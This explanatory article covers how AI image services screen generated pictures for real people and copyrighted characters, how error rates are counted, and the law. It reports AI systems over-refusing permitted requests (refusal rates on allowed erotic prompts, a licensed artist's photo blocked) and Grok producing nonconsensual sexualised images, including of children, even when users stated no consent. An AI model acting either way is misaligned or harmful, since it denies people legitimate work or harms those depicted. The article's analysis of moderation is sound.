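# Screening AI-generated images for real people and copyrighted characters: what checking the output can and cannot do

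## What an output check is and how its errors are counted

Text-to-image services such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini generate pictures from a written request, sometimes with an uploaded photograph. The companies use other models to detect material that their rules forbid. An output check is an automated inspection of the generated image before the user sees it. A prompt check comes earlier and covers the user's text or uploaded images. Both look for material ranging from nudity to extremist symbols, but some of the hardest cases require recognizing who or what a picture shows, such as a real politician, a film studio's cartoon character, or members of a religion in a demeaning scene.

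### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a senator shaking hands with a famous cartoon character. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, describes the stages that follow.

Before a request reaches the image model, large language models compare it with OpenAI's policies, and a request that fails is refused. (In the first version of this system, the chat model did this itself and could decline to call the image tool, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).) If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks all the text and any uploaded images. OpenAI trained it to reason about the intent of a prompt and about the content policies. The system also analyses the text and images together, since a harmless photograph and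 a harmless-looking sentence can combine into a malicious edit. A violation at this stage stops the process before an image is generated. Otherwise the image model generates a picture, the safety reasoning model inspects it, and the service displays or withholds it.

Google's arrangement is much the same. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini image generation lists a refusal by the model, a filter on the prompt and a filter on the finished image, with separate error codes for the two filters. The codes show what Google checks for at each stage. "Celebrity" has one code for prompts and another for images, while "Vulgar" exists only for prompts and "People/Face" only for images. Checking for faces in the image makes sense because a prompt can produce them without mentioning them, as a request for a busy street probably will.

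Either check can block a request. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that its researchers encountered both in September 2026, when they tried out a GPT-based image service for preparing research images. Their first request passed the prompt check but failed the output check. They then described the task as removing identifying features from faces, and the prompt check rejected that version under its public-figure category.

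### Why the words are not enough

A prompt specifies very little of a picture, so a service that inspects only the prompt could save some computing but can miss objectionable content. When a user types "a doctor", the model supplies the face, age, skin colour, clothes and room, and any of these might be objectionable. A model can also draw a well-known character when the user never typed its name.

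Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, gave this gap a definition. Let H be a function that scores how harmful something is, t the prompt, i the image that the model makes from it, and τ a margin that the service chooses. Harm amplification occurs when

H(i) > H(t) + τ

or in words, when the picture is worse than the request by more than the margin. Their examples, from the older model Stable Diffusion 2.1, include sexual or violent pictures that came from prompts about a person eating popcorn while crying and about a completely normal human hand. The prompt "black gay man" could bring back sexualised images that nobody had asked for. A prompt check has nothing to catch in any of these.

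Cleaning the training data makes a model's output safer, but some unsafe pictures remain. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on collections that differed in their share of unsafe pictures. Even after they removed every training image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the pictures in their test were unsafe. A working service can also check the finished picture. In the tests behind OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the image layer caught 129 of 685 violating pictures that the prompt layer would have let through.

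Giving an output check the prompt as well as the image can help it, but the check may then rely too much on the prompt. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) reports that deployed image-editing systems based their decisions more on the wording of the request than on the content of the picture. A team that wants to know how well its output check judges images should therefore also test it without the prompt.

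### Three things to look for

A particular real person is the most definite target. Photographs of them exist and, apart from some doubtful cases, a generated image either contains their likeness (a depiction by which viewers can recognise them) or doesn't.

A protected character exists only in depictions. Artists redraw it in new styles, costumes and proportions, so no single picture defines its appearance, and it often closely resembles related characters, rivals and imitations. Someone usually owns the rights to it, so the reason for blocking its image is quite different from the reason for blocking a fake photograph of a senator.

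Demographic concepts are social categories, such as gender, race, religion or age, that an image depicts or implies. They have no individual to match and no owner to ask, and the presence of the category is almost never offensive in itself. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, recalls that OpenAI's model used to refuse requests to make a person's eyes look more Asian or to make a person heavier, which implied that those traits were offensive. A check on demographic concepts therefore has to detect degrading treatment of a group, which is harder than detecting the group alone.

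### Four kinds of detector

The oldest of the four approaches is a classifier trained for fixed categories. Engineers train it on many labelled examples, and it learns to give each new image a score for every label. OpenAI's 2025 system ran one on uploaded photographs, using three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, and photorealistic child. Such a model can't identify who the adult is, and adding a category requires collecting new examples and training again.

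Another method compares embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from images so that similar images get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A service can store embeddings of forty pictures of a cartoon character and measure how close each new image is to them. Some models also compute embeddings of words that can be compared with those of images. Hao and colleagues used one of these models, CLIP, to score pictures by their average similarity to a list of words describing a harm.

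Face matching is a specialised form of the same idea. The software locates a face, computes an embedding designed to capture identity and little else, and compares it with a reference gallery of stored images of the people the service wants to recognise. It can't identify someone who isn't in the gallery, however famous they are.

The newest kind is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. It can describe the picture, and ordinary software then searches the description for forbidden names or concepts. It can also answer a direct question or apply a written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave such models a description of each label, followed by the community guidelines of the social network Bluesky as the reasoning behind the labels, and asked them to label each post. OpenAI's safety reasoning model belongs to this family.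 These models are convenient because changing the rule can be as simple as editing a paragraph.

In *Do You See What I See?*, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) distinguished matching tools, which compare content with known items, from predictive tools, which try to identify characteristics of previously unseen content. Their report predates today's vision-language models, and the matching tools they described mostly found copies of known files. Generated pictures are new, so they are rarely copies of a known file, but the distinction still helps in choosing a detector. Embedding comparison and face matching depend on stored references, which a service can extend by adding a picture. Classifiers and vision-language models depend on what they learned in training, which is harder to inspect and slower to change.

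### Counting the errors

Any detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss a forbidden image or flag an acceptable one. For example, if 20 images in a batch of 100 break the rules, the detector can miss some of those 20 or wrongly flag some of the other 80.

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden image | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable image | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

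The standard measures, which Google defines in its teaching material for machine learning, come straight from the cells.

- **Recall** is the share of forbidden images that the check flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged images that deserved it: 18 of 22, or about 82%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of acceptable images that the check flags: 4 of 80, or 5%.
- **The base rate** is the share of all images that really contain what the check looks for: 20 of 100, or 20%.

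Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because the same four mistakes affect both. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that are wrongly flagged, so people who make such images face a 5% rate in this batch. A reviewer looking only at the flagged images would be able to measure precision, which is the share of them that were flagged correctly. When the service blocks an image that its rules allow because of a wrong flag, the result is called over-refusal.

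Most detectors give each image a score, and the service flags images that score at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more misses. In the batch above, a higher threshold might flag 14 forbidden images and one acceptable one. Precision would rise to 93% and recall would fall to 70%, with no change in the detector. Which setting is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. OpenAI set its 2025 person classifier to treat borderline faces as children, and accepted that it would misclassify some young-looking adults.

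Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of images that are forbidden. A fifth of the invented batch was forbidden, which may suit a test set but would be alarmingly high for ordinary traffic. If only one image in 1,000 is forbidden, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, then 100,000 images include 100 forbidden ones, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 images. Precision falls from 82% to under 2%, and a reviewer would open more than fifty acceptable images for every forbidden one.

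Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is also misleading when forbidden images are rare. If one image in 1,000 is forbidden, a check that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Shenkman and colleagues make this point about terrorist propaganda and call claims of "99.9% accuracy" practically meaningless.

Readers should know what a test contained before interpreting its results. OpenAI's 2026 safety test sorts outcomes into three groups: the system generated a safe picture, it blocked an unsafe one, or an unsafe one would have reached the user. All of the prompts were attempts to get a violating image. That is a reasonable way to look for misses, but it doesn't count acceptable pictures that ordinary users asked for and didn't get, so the results can't be used to calculate precision or the false positive rate in normal use.

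### What an image shows, and whether showing it is wrong

A policy determines which 20 images in the table are forbidden, and a different policy would change the counts. *InGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for image models, tests the filter with a policy that controls five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. Recall is calculated only for those five. If the filter flags Nobita, who appears alongside Doraemon, or the manga hero Luffy, or a round blue robot animal that resembles Doraemon, the test records a false positive. But Luffy is also a copyrighted character, and a service that had promised his owners protection would count that flag as correct.

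Checking an image involves two questions. The first is what the image depicts, such as a particular senator, a particular character, or a person praying. The second is whether depicting it is wrong in this context and for this user. The pixels can provide much of the information needed to answer the first question, but they often aren't enough to answer the second, because it depends on facts outside the image.

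An output check cannot tell whether a person consented to the use of their likeness. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using someone's likeness without their consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Even a perfect face matcher would establish only whose likeness it is. OpenAI's video app Sora, which closed in April 2026, therefore relied on information from outside the image. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that users who uploaded a photograph of other people had to attest that they had those people's consent, and that OpenAI took measures to block public figures except for those who had enrolled their own likeness. The correct verdict on a video of an actor could therefore depend on an enrolment record rather than on how the video looked.

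A service with no record of licences will make mistakes that better image recognition can't fix. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on a Google developer forum, Xerost describes building a video service around an artist who had signed a licence for AI-generated video. Google's system rejected the artist's reference photograph at the prompt check because it contained a prominent individual. If this one developer's account is accurate, the filter correctly identified a prominent person. The result was a true positive for a detector of famous faces, but a false positive under a rule that bans only unlicensed likenesses. A more accurate face matcher would be even more likely to block the artist.

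Judging an image's purpose raises the same difficulty. Jang gives the example of the swastika, which appears in hateful images but also in educational and cultural ones, and says that OpenAI preferred to work on distinguishing harmful uses rather than ban the symbol outright. The rest of the picture sometimes helps, for instance if it shows a museum label or a crowd giving salutes. Shenkman and colleagues found automated tools more dependable on objective features, such as whether an image contains blood or a discrete object, than on judgements that need context. Models have improved a great deal since 2021 and can now use far more of the visible context, but a check of the image alone can't use context that isn't in the frame.

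One partial remedy is to let the detector return "underdetermined" when the image isn't enough to decide. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models used in moderation, includes a task in which the model gets a policy rule and an image with no accompanying text, and must judge whether the image is enough to settle the case. The permitted answers include "underdetermined", which will often be correct for likenesses and characters. The service then needs a consent record, a licence list or a person to supply the missing fact.

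## Deciding which images of real people to stop

"Harmful images of real people" is too vague a category for a detector or a human reviewer to apply. People have several reasons to object to a generated picture of themselves, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

### Four harms

Sexual images made without consent cause the clearest harm. If someone asks a service to undress a colleague in a photograph, the result humiliates her even when everyone who sees it knows that a computer made it, so labelling it "AI-generated" helps her very little. An image counts as this kind of harm only if it is sexual, shows a recognisable person and was made without that person's consent. The same picture of an invented woman, or of a model who had agreed to it, might break some other rule but would not fall into this category.

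Fabricated events and statements do their harm when people believe them. Suppose a user generates a photograph of a senator taking an envelope of cash. Viewers who think it is real will think worse of the senator and may vote differently. In this case, a label would remove much of the harm, and so would drawing the scene as a newspaper cartoon, which hardly anyone would mistake for evidence.

Using a person's likeness commercially without permission can harm them even when the image is flattering. An actor shown in an advertisement for diet pills without her agreement loses a fee and some control over what the public thinks she endorses. Galindo (2026), in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, reports that the head of the talent agency CAA wants federal protection against unauthorised replicas. The objection is that the actor has not signed a contract, and it no longer applies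 if she does.

Harassment of private people is the hardest of these to write a rule for. A teenager can upload a classmate's photograph, ask for a version in which she is crying or lying in a coffin, and send it to the whole class every morning. The picture contains no nudity, isn't deceptive and isn't used to sell anything. Another user might request the same edit of his own photograph as a joke. Most of the harm comes from who sends the picture to whom and how often, which the image generator's operator usually doesn't know.

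### What Grok produced

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, makes the chatbot Grok, which users of Musk's social network X can call on there. In late 2025 and early 2026 they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and get back a sexualised version. A picture and a few words were enough, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Users worked from ordinary photographs posted online, and the people depicted included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes.

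AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images it examined contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these showed people presenting as women. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites a broader estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

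These figures are based on what the pictures show, so we can't tell from them how many of the adults had consented. Presumably a few users were playing with photographs of themselves. Consent is irrelevant for the 23,000 images of children, because no one's agreement would make such an image acceptable. A check for sexualised children is still difficult, partly because it has to judge age, but it doesn't need a record of consent.

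In January, X said that it had taken measures to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, welcomed this but kept its investigation open. X also announced that it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, and it restricted the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Under the geographic block, whether an image was allowed depended on the user's location, which can't be determined by inspecting the image. Charging for the tools may reduce the number of people who misuse them, but it doesn't help to identify which images to stop.

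The changes didn't end the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit generated content still on the Grok platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented. The limits of image recognition can't explain that failure, since the users had stated the lack of consent in the prompt.

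Nearly a year on, the main regulators have not reached a decision. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom set aside the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. It is now concentrating on X's duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke these duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. The largest possible fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* reports that, because of the scope of Britain's Online Safety Act, the investigation into X, which carried the pictures,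 doesn't cover xAI, the company that built the model.

The Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a private case against xAI, asking the High Court to order the company to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. She found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Her article is an opinion piece, and some of its other charges against xAI rest on lawsuits and leaked documents, but the omission from the reports is on the public record. A company that never lists its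 image generator as a risk has little reason to decide which images its output check should stop.

### Famous and unknown targets

Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence against trying to stop sexual images by recognising the people most likely to appear in them. They measured who is targeted on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images of real people. They collected 80,366 posts made between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos as AI-generated. They then sorted these by whether the person shown was a celebrity, including any online influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

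| | Celebrity | Not a celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 46.53% | 53.47% |
| Videos | 39.74% | 60.26% |
| All items | 44.22% | 55.78% |

The percentages are shares of items, so they don't measure how many different people were affected. The items depicted about 2,700 celebrities. The researchers believe there were far more non-celebrities, each appearing in only a few items, and found that pictures of them rarely left the thread where they first appeared. Non-celebrities made up an even larger share of requests, outnumbering celebrities by nearly three to one.

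The claim that non-celebrities make up more than half is less certain than a figure with two decimal places makes it look. Two AI agents assigned the labels, the second checking the first, and they were right on 88 of 100 hand-labelled images. If all the mistakes ran in one direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be as high as about 68% or as low as about 44%, which would still be very large.

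The paper contrasts its result with 4.7% in earlier research and describes a shift towards ordinary people. Some of that difference must come from where the researchers looked, since one of the main sites in the earlier work allowed only celebrity targets. The new board has the opposite bias, if anything, because anyone can post a photograph of someone they know and request an image. The board also doesn't represent the traffic of a commercial service, because most of the material came from models that people can download and run themselves, where no company inspects the output.

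Still, the 50 most targeted celebrities accounted for only 38.35% of the celebrity items, or about 17% of all items. Even a perfect matcher with all 2,700 celebrities in its reference gallery would miss more than half of all items. The people in the missed items are not in any gallery of celebrities, so a rule that protects them has to work without identifying them.

### The law in late 2026

No single law covers all four harms. Legislators have mostly addressed them separately, and the laws differ in whether they restrict making an image, publishing it or profiting from it.

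The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a computer-made image that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the Act exempts matters of public concern. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty applies to a social network with a built-in generator, but probably not to a generator that shows a picture only to the user who asked for it.

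State publicity laws are much older and mainly cover commercial use. California's Civil Code lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their likeness on products or in advertising without their consent, and New York has a similar statute for advertising and trade. Some states have added rules for digital replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 can make a company liable for supplying a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's likenesses or voices without authorisation. A general image service could reasonably argue that this isn't its primary purpose. California also has a newer provision on replicas of dead personalities, but it applies to films and sound recordings and so doesn't cover most still images.

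The NO FAKES bill would create a national right protecting the voice and visual likeness of all Americans, famous or not, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explains. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that a platform could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June, but lawmakers were still debating it in late November.

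Their main worry is free speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The size of the penalty gives this objection some force. A platform facing a $750,000 penalty for leaving up one unlicensed picture, and none for taking down a lawful parody, would set its threshold to err toward removal.

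In 2025, Denmark's government circulated a draft copyright law that would forbid publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The ban would cover imitations even if they are neither sexual nor used commercially. Satire and parody would be exempt, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests.

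The European Union has two relevant sets of rules, both in its AI Act. One concerns deception. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

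The other is a ban on nudification systems, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amending regulation, describes the terms. The ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such output, or if its design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it. Someone who uses a system in their work breaks the rule only if they use it specifically to make the forbidden material.

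For a general image service, the condition about technical measures matters most. A provider can foresee that any model able to edit photographs of people can also undress them, so its defence depends on its safeguards, and an output check is an obvious one. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.

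The next table separates what an output check could hope to see from what it would have to learn some other way.

| Law or proposal | Visible in the picture | Not visible in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate content, realism | Lack of consent, harm, publication |
| State publicity laws | A recognisable face, perhaps a product or slogan | Lack of consent, use in advertising or trade |
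| NO FAKES bill | A realistic likeness | Lack of a licence |
| Danish draft | A realistic likeness, sometimes obvious parody | Lack of consent, publication |
| EU nudification ban | Intimate or sexual content, realism | Lack of consent, quality of the provider's safeguards |
| EU deepfake labelling | Realism, presence of a visible label | Whether the scene really happened |

Most of these laws also require that the person be identifiable, which can only partly be judged from the image. A neighbour may recognise a face that a detector cannot identify. Consent or a licence is the deciding fact for every entry except the labelling rule.

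### From a law to a rule

The service can't see whether the person shown has consented, so it needs a rule based on something it can see or already knows. For sexual images, the usual rule is to withhold any realistic picture that seems to show a real person, regardless of consent, even if that person is the user. An uploaded photograph gives the service good reason to think that a real person is involved without having to identify them, so the rule can protect the unknown people who make up so much of the 4chan sample.

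Such a broad rule also blocks some acceptable pictures. In 2025 OpenAI tested its image system on 364 prompts that human testers had written about erotic content. With filters on prompts and finished images, the system avoided producing a violating picture 97.1% of the time and refused 8.8% of the requests that the rules allowed. When the chat model could refuse as well, the system avoided violating pictures 97.9% of the time but refused 11.6% of allowed requests. Testers choose prompts close to the limit of what the rules allow, so ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals. Many people would accept those refusals for sexual images, given how much harm a single missed image can do to someone.

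The same approach works poorly for the other harms. Blocking every realistic picture of a politician would stop the image of the senator with the envelope, but it would also stop an illustration for a history lesson. Blocking every famous face would stop both the false diet-pill advertisement and the licensed one, as the developer with the signed artist found. No visible feature distinguishes the picture of the classmate in the coffin from a Halloween card. A service can respond to these harms with narrower rules, labels, terms of use and a complaints process, and must then decide how much to permit in the meantime.

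### OpenAI and public figures

OpenAI has tried both a broad ban and a permissive rule. For its earlier DALL·E models, it used technical measures meant to prevent any image of a public figure. In March 2025, it announced that ChatGPT's new image generator would depict adult public figures, subject to the limits it already applied when users edited photographs of real people. OpenAI would still try to block erotic, violent or hateful material that broke its policies, and photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

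Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave her reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. One was that she wanted the policy to apply equally to everyone, without the company deciding who was "important enough" for special treatment. A ban on public figures does raise this problem, because somebody has to decide who counts as one. Cui and colleagues set the cutoff for influencers at 10,000 followers, which was reasonable for a study, but it would be odd for a person to gain or lose protection because of one follower.

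She also argued that staff at AI companies should not be the arbiters of what people may create, and that they keep discovering good uses they had not imagined. She thought companies notice the harm from a bad picture but overlook the jokes, lessons and ideas that a filter prevents. Pictures that nobody made are hard to measure, so this argument can't settle how much harm the freedom is worth. It does correct a bias, because companies are more likely to hear from a senator angry about a picture than from a teacher who gave up on making one.

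The case for allowing images of public figures is strongest for satire and political speech, which OpenAI named among the uses it hoped to open up, along with educational and historical ones. People have long mocked their rulers by drawing them. If a prime minister could forbid unflattering pictures, the most powerful people would have the most control over how others depict them, and a blanket ban gives them that control without their asking. The argument is more complicated for realistic images. A caricature is obviously a joke, but a photorealistic picture of the prime minister asleep in parliament may be made as satire and then taken as evidence by someone who sees it reposted without the caption. A service could treat the two differently, since style is visible in the image, but some satire works only because it looks real.

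The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that principle was not the only reason for the new rules. It pointed to competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images at the time, and to political pressure in the United States for looser moderation. Both may well have played a part. But Jang's arguments don't depend on her employer's motives. OpenAI also kept its limits on sexual images, the area where Grok failed nine months later.

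The more serious objection is that an opt-out puts the burden on the person depicted. She has to learn that the service can draw her, find the form, prove who she is, and do the same again with the next company. Until she does, the company treats her silence as permission. A film star has an agent to handle this, but a local councillor or a woman who was briefly in the news probably doesn't, and she may hear about the opt-out list only after someone has sent her the picture. The company must also be able to recognise her to honour her request, which will usually mean storing pictures of her face and dealing with biometric privacy law.

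The opt-out list fits private people even less well. Jang offered it to anyone OpenAI's models could depict. When users can only type a request, that means people whose faces the model learned in training, who are mostly famous, but once users can upload a photograph, it means everybody. A reader of her post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Few such people would think of registering with an image generator in case a classmate or a former partner used it against them.

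The alternative is to require permission first. The NO FAKES bill leans towards this with its licences, and OpenAI itself did it in Sora, which blocked public figures unless they had enrolled. Requiring permission moves the burden to the user and the company, but it would also end most satire, because people seldom agree to be satirised. One rule for all pictures of real people therefore seems a mistake. OpenAI's 2025 policy already made the most important exception by banning sexual deepfakes of anyone, whether or not they had opted out. The opt-out list mattered for other pictures, where an opt-out is much easier to defend for a head of government than for a user's classmate.

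## Deciding which images of characters to stop

A service that withholds a picture of Darth Vader is usually protecting Disney, which owns the copyright, since a fictional character has no privacy and can't give or refuse consent. Copyright gives the owner of a creative work control over copies of it and new works based on it. In the United States, this control can extend to the character itself, apart from any single picture. Disney can therefore object to an image of Darth Vader on a surfboard, even though he never surfs in the films.

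### When a character has its own copyright

Nobody can own the wicked stepmother or the detective in a raincoat, because such figures are too general. The usual test for a character that somebody can own comes from *DC Comics v. Towle*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2015. Mark Towle sold replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car. Its design had changed repeatedly since the 1940s, so the court had to decide whether there was still one Batmobile for him to copy. It held that there was. Under its test, copyright protects a character that

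- has physical as well as conceptual qualities;
- is recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, with consistent traits, although its appearance may vary;
- is especially distinctive and has some unique elements of expression.

The Moodsters, five cartoon characters each with a colour and an emotion, failed this test in 2020. Their creator, Denise Daniels, had sued Disney over the film *Inside Out*. The Ninth Circuit ruled that colour-coded emotions are an idea, which anyone may use, and that the Moodsters had looked very different from one version to the next. Famous film characters pass much more easily. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the judge cited *Towle* and found that dozens of the studios' characters met the standard.

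A studio therefore owns a combination of traits that stays recognizable when the character is redrawn. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), which opened their case against the image service Midjourney, describes the Minions by their yellow capsule shape, one or two brown eyes, black gloves, metal goggles, and lack of visible noses and ears. A detector could look for each of these traits. But a yellow capsule with goggles might be a Minion, a legal imitation or a toy submarine, and no statute sets how many traits an image must share with a character to infringe.

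Courts decide such cases by testing for substantial similarity. The owner must first prove copying, since an artist who arrives at the same figure independently hasn't infringed. For an image model, evidence that its training data included pictures of the character would strongly support a claim of copying. The owner must then show that the new picture takes enough protected expression. Courts in the Ninth Circuit use two tests for this. The extrinsic test compares specific elements of the works, often with expert help, after setting aside ideas and stock features. Under the intrinsic test, a jury decides whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar in their overall concept and feel. A model's similarity score might inform the extrinsic comparison, but nobody has established a score above which similarity becomes substantial.

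Even a close copy can be lawful if it is fair use. US courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that a parody needs to borrow from the work it mocks, while satire aimed at something else has less justification for borrowing. So a cartoon of Elsa, the ice queen of *Frozen*, freezing parents' wallets in a Disney shop has a better claim to fair use than one of her freezing a finance minister's budget, even though the two pictures could look much alike.

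A parody can also lose because it copies too much. In the early 1970s, underground cartoonists called the Air Pirates drew Mickey Mouse taking drugs and having sex. Disney sued, and in 1978 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the cartoonists had copied more of the drawings than the parody needed. An output check that respected fair use would have to identify the joke and its target, then estimate how much copying the joke required. A good vision-language model could produce a sensible assessment of each, but judges disagree about such cases even after months of argument.

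### A picture captioned "Mickey Mouse"

A captioning model, a vision-language model used to describe images in words, might return "Mickey Mouse steering a boat". Even if this caption is accurate, it may not be enough for the service to decide whether the picture infringes.

Mickey Mouse's US copyright is expiring in stages. Copyright in films of his era lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication, so *Steamboat Willie*, released in 1928, entered the public domain, where anyone may use it, at the start of 2024. Features added to the character later enter the public domain on their own dates.

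| Feature of the drawing | First appearance | US copyright in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white Mickey with bare hands | *Steamboat Willie*, 1928 | Expired at the start of 2024 |
| White gloves | Cartoons of 1929 | Expired at the start of 2025 |
| Eyes with pupils | Redesign of the late 1930s | Lasts into the 2030s, if the change is original enough |
| Sorcerer's red robe and blue hat | *Fantasia*, 1940 | Lasts until the end of 2035 |

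The originality condition comes from cases such as *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014), which concerned Sherlock Holmes. Most of the Holmes stories were in the public domain, but ten late ones weren't. The federal appeals court in Chicago let writers use Holmes as he appeared in the older stories and left the estate only the original features that the late ones had added. By the same reasoning, Disney can still protect Mickey Mouse's sorcerer costume, but it is debatable whether the pupils later added to his eyes are original enough to protect.

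A more detailed caption that lists features such as gloves, pupils and a pointed hat would help, because ordinary software could then look up whether each is still under copyright, though someone would have to update the table every January. But a caption can't show whether the user has a licence. An unlicensed T-shirt seller and a designer at a toy company licensed by Disney might generate identical pictures of Mickey in the sorcerer's hat. The designer's picture doesn't infringe, but the seller's probably does. A third user may want the 1928 version of Mickey for a horror-film poster. Copyright law now allows that, but the poster could still infringe Disney's trademarks if it leads people to think Disney made the film.

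A list of names is even cruder. For example, the five-character policy in the *InGuard* tests includes Snow White, but Disney owns only its own version of her, and anyone may illustrate the German folk tale she comes from.

### The user or the service

When a picture infringes, the copyright owner has to decide whether to sue the user who requested it, the service whose model generated it, or both.

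Under US law, the owner can try to hold the service liable in several ways. The service infringes directly if it makes, displays or distributes the copy itself. To decide this, courts look for the party whose own act caused the copying. If the user infringed, the service may still be liable. Vicarious liability applies to a company that has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it, even if the company didn't know about it. Contributory liability applies to a company that intentionally helps others infringe.

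The user of an image generator may supply only a few words, leaving the model to supply the rest of the picture. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". The model supplied his face, his fur and everything else. This weakens the comparison a service might make to a shop with a photocopier, where the customer who copies a book is the infringer, because that customer brings the book. Robert Rosenberg, a lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), contrasted Midjourney with a video host: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work."

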